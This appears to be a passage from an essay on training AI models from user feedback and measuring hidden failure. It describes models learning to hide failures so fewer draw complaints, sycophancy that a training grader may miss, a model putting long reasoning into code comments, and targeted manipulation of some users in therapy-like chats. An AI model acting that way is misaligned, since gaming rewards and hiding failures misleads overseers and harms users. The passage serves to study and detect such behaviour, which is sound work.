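The simplest protection is to watch a signal without training on it, as Sheahan did with users' sentiment. Meta's heart predictor forecast hearts reliably when used this way. Across ten model versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the predictor's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. The score didn't measure whether a version was more helpful.

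A developer that doesn't train on complaints but releases only the versions with the fewest is still optimising for fewer complaints, though more weakly. It also gives up information that could improve the assistant. A compromise is to use complaints to find suspicious work, have qualified reviewers judge it, and train on their verdicts. This keeps the assistant from learning from unfair complaints, but it still misses failures that nobody complains about.

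Developers can also count missing data as bad, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice about runs that exceed the maximum length. Some developers discard these runs, but Cursor found no benefit in doing so at small scale and kept them. The report cites another team's finding that discarding them made outputs grow too quickly.

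This rule can go too far when the missing data is a user's response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. Someone who takes 11 seconds to read a good suggestion counts as rejecting it. If a chatbot's developer treated every silent exit as a failure, training would reward the chatbot for keeping satisfied people talking. Developers should penalise gaps that the system causes, such as crashes and invalid calls, but treat a user's silence as unknown.

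A held-out measure, which plays no part in training, can expose cheating that improves the main score. Cursor tests new versions of its model on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. It also watches for new behaviors during training, and noticed the model writing long reasoning into code comments and using only the terminal. Once Cursor penalizes such a behavior, though, the behavior's frequency is no longer an independent measure. Even CursorBench will become less independent if the company uses it to choose among hundreds of versions.

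The measure must also cover the situations in which training went wrong. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the harm because the model misbehaved only with particular users and requests.

The most direct way to estimate *p* is to have independent reviewers judge attempts in randomly chosen sessions before seeing how the user responded. The share of attempts they judge to be failures estimates *p*, and the share of those failures that drew a response estimates *q*. Developers can check *e* by giving each version the same tasks, and *r* by comparing the raw logs with the data that reaches training. In the invented example, reviewers would find failures in about 20 per cent of attempts both before and after the assistant learned to hide them, but the share of failures that drew a response would fall from half to a fifth.

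OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that, in a random sample of responses from early live tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent lower among paid users. Because the sample was random, the result didn't depend on users complaining. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the live figures, some of the decline could reflect the model learning to be sycophantic in ways that grader misses.

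Confirming small improvements this way requires reviewing many sessions. If *p* starts at 20 per cent, reviewers would need about 70,000 sessions from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relative fall of 3 per cent, roughly the size of Cursor's reduction in dissatisfied follow-ups. A developer who releases several versions a day can't review each one so thoroughly, but could compare versions released several months apart, when the accumulated change should be larger.

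To find rare, targeted harm, reviewers need to sample the kind of conversation where it occurs. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations resemble therapy and an assistant manipulates 2 per cent of the people in them. One conversation in 5,000 would be harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 would have an 82 per cent chance of containing none. If reviewers instead drew 500 of the therapy-like conversations at random, they would expect to find about 10 harmful ones.
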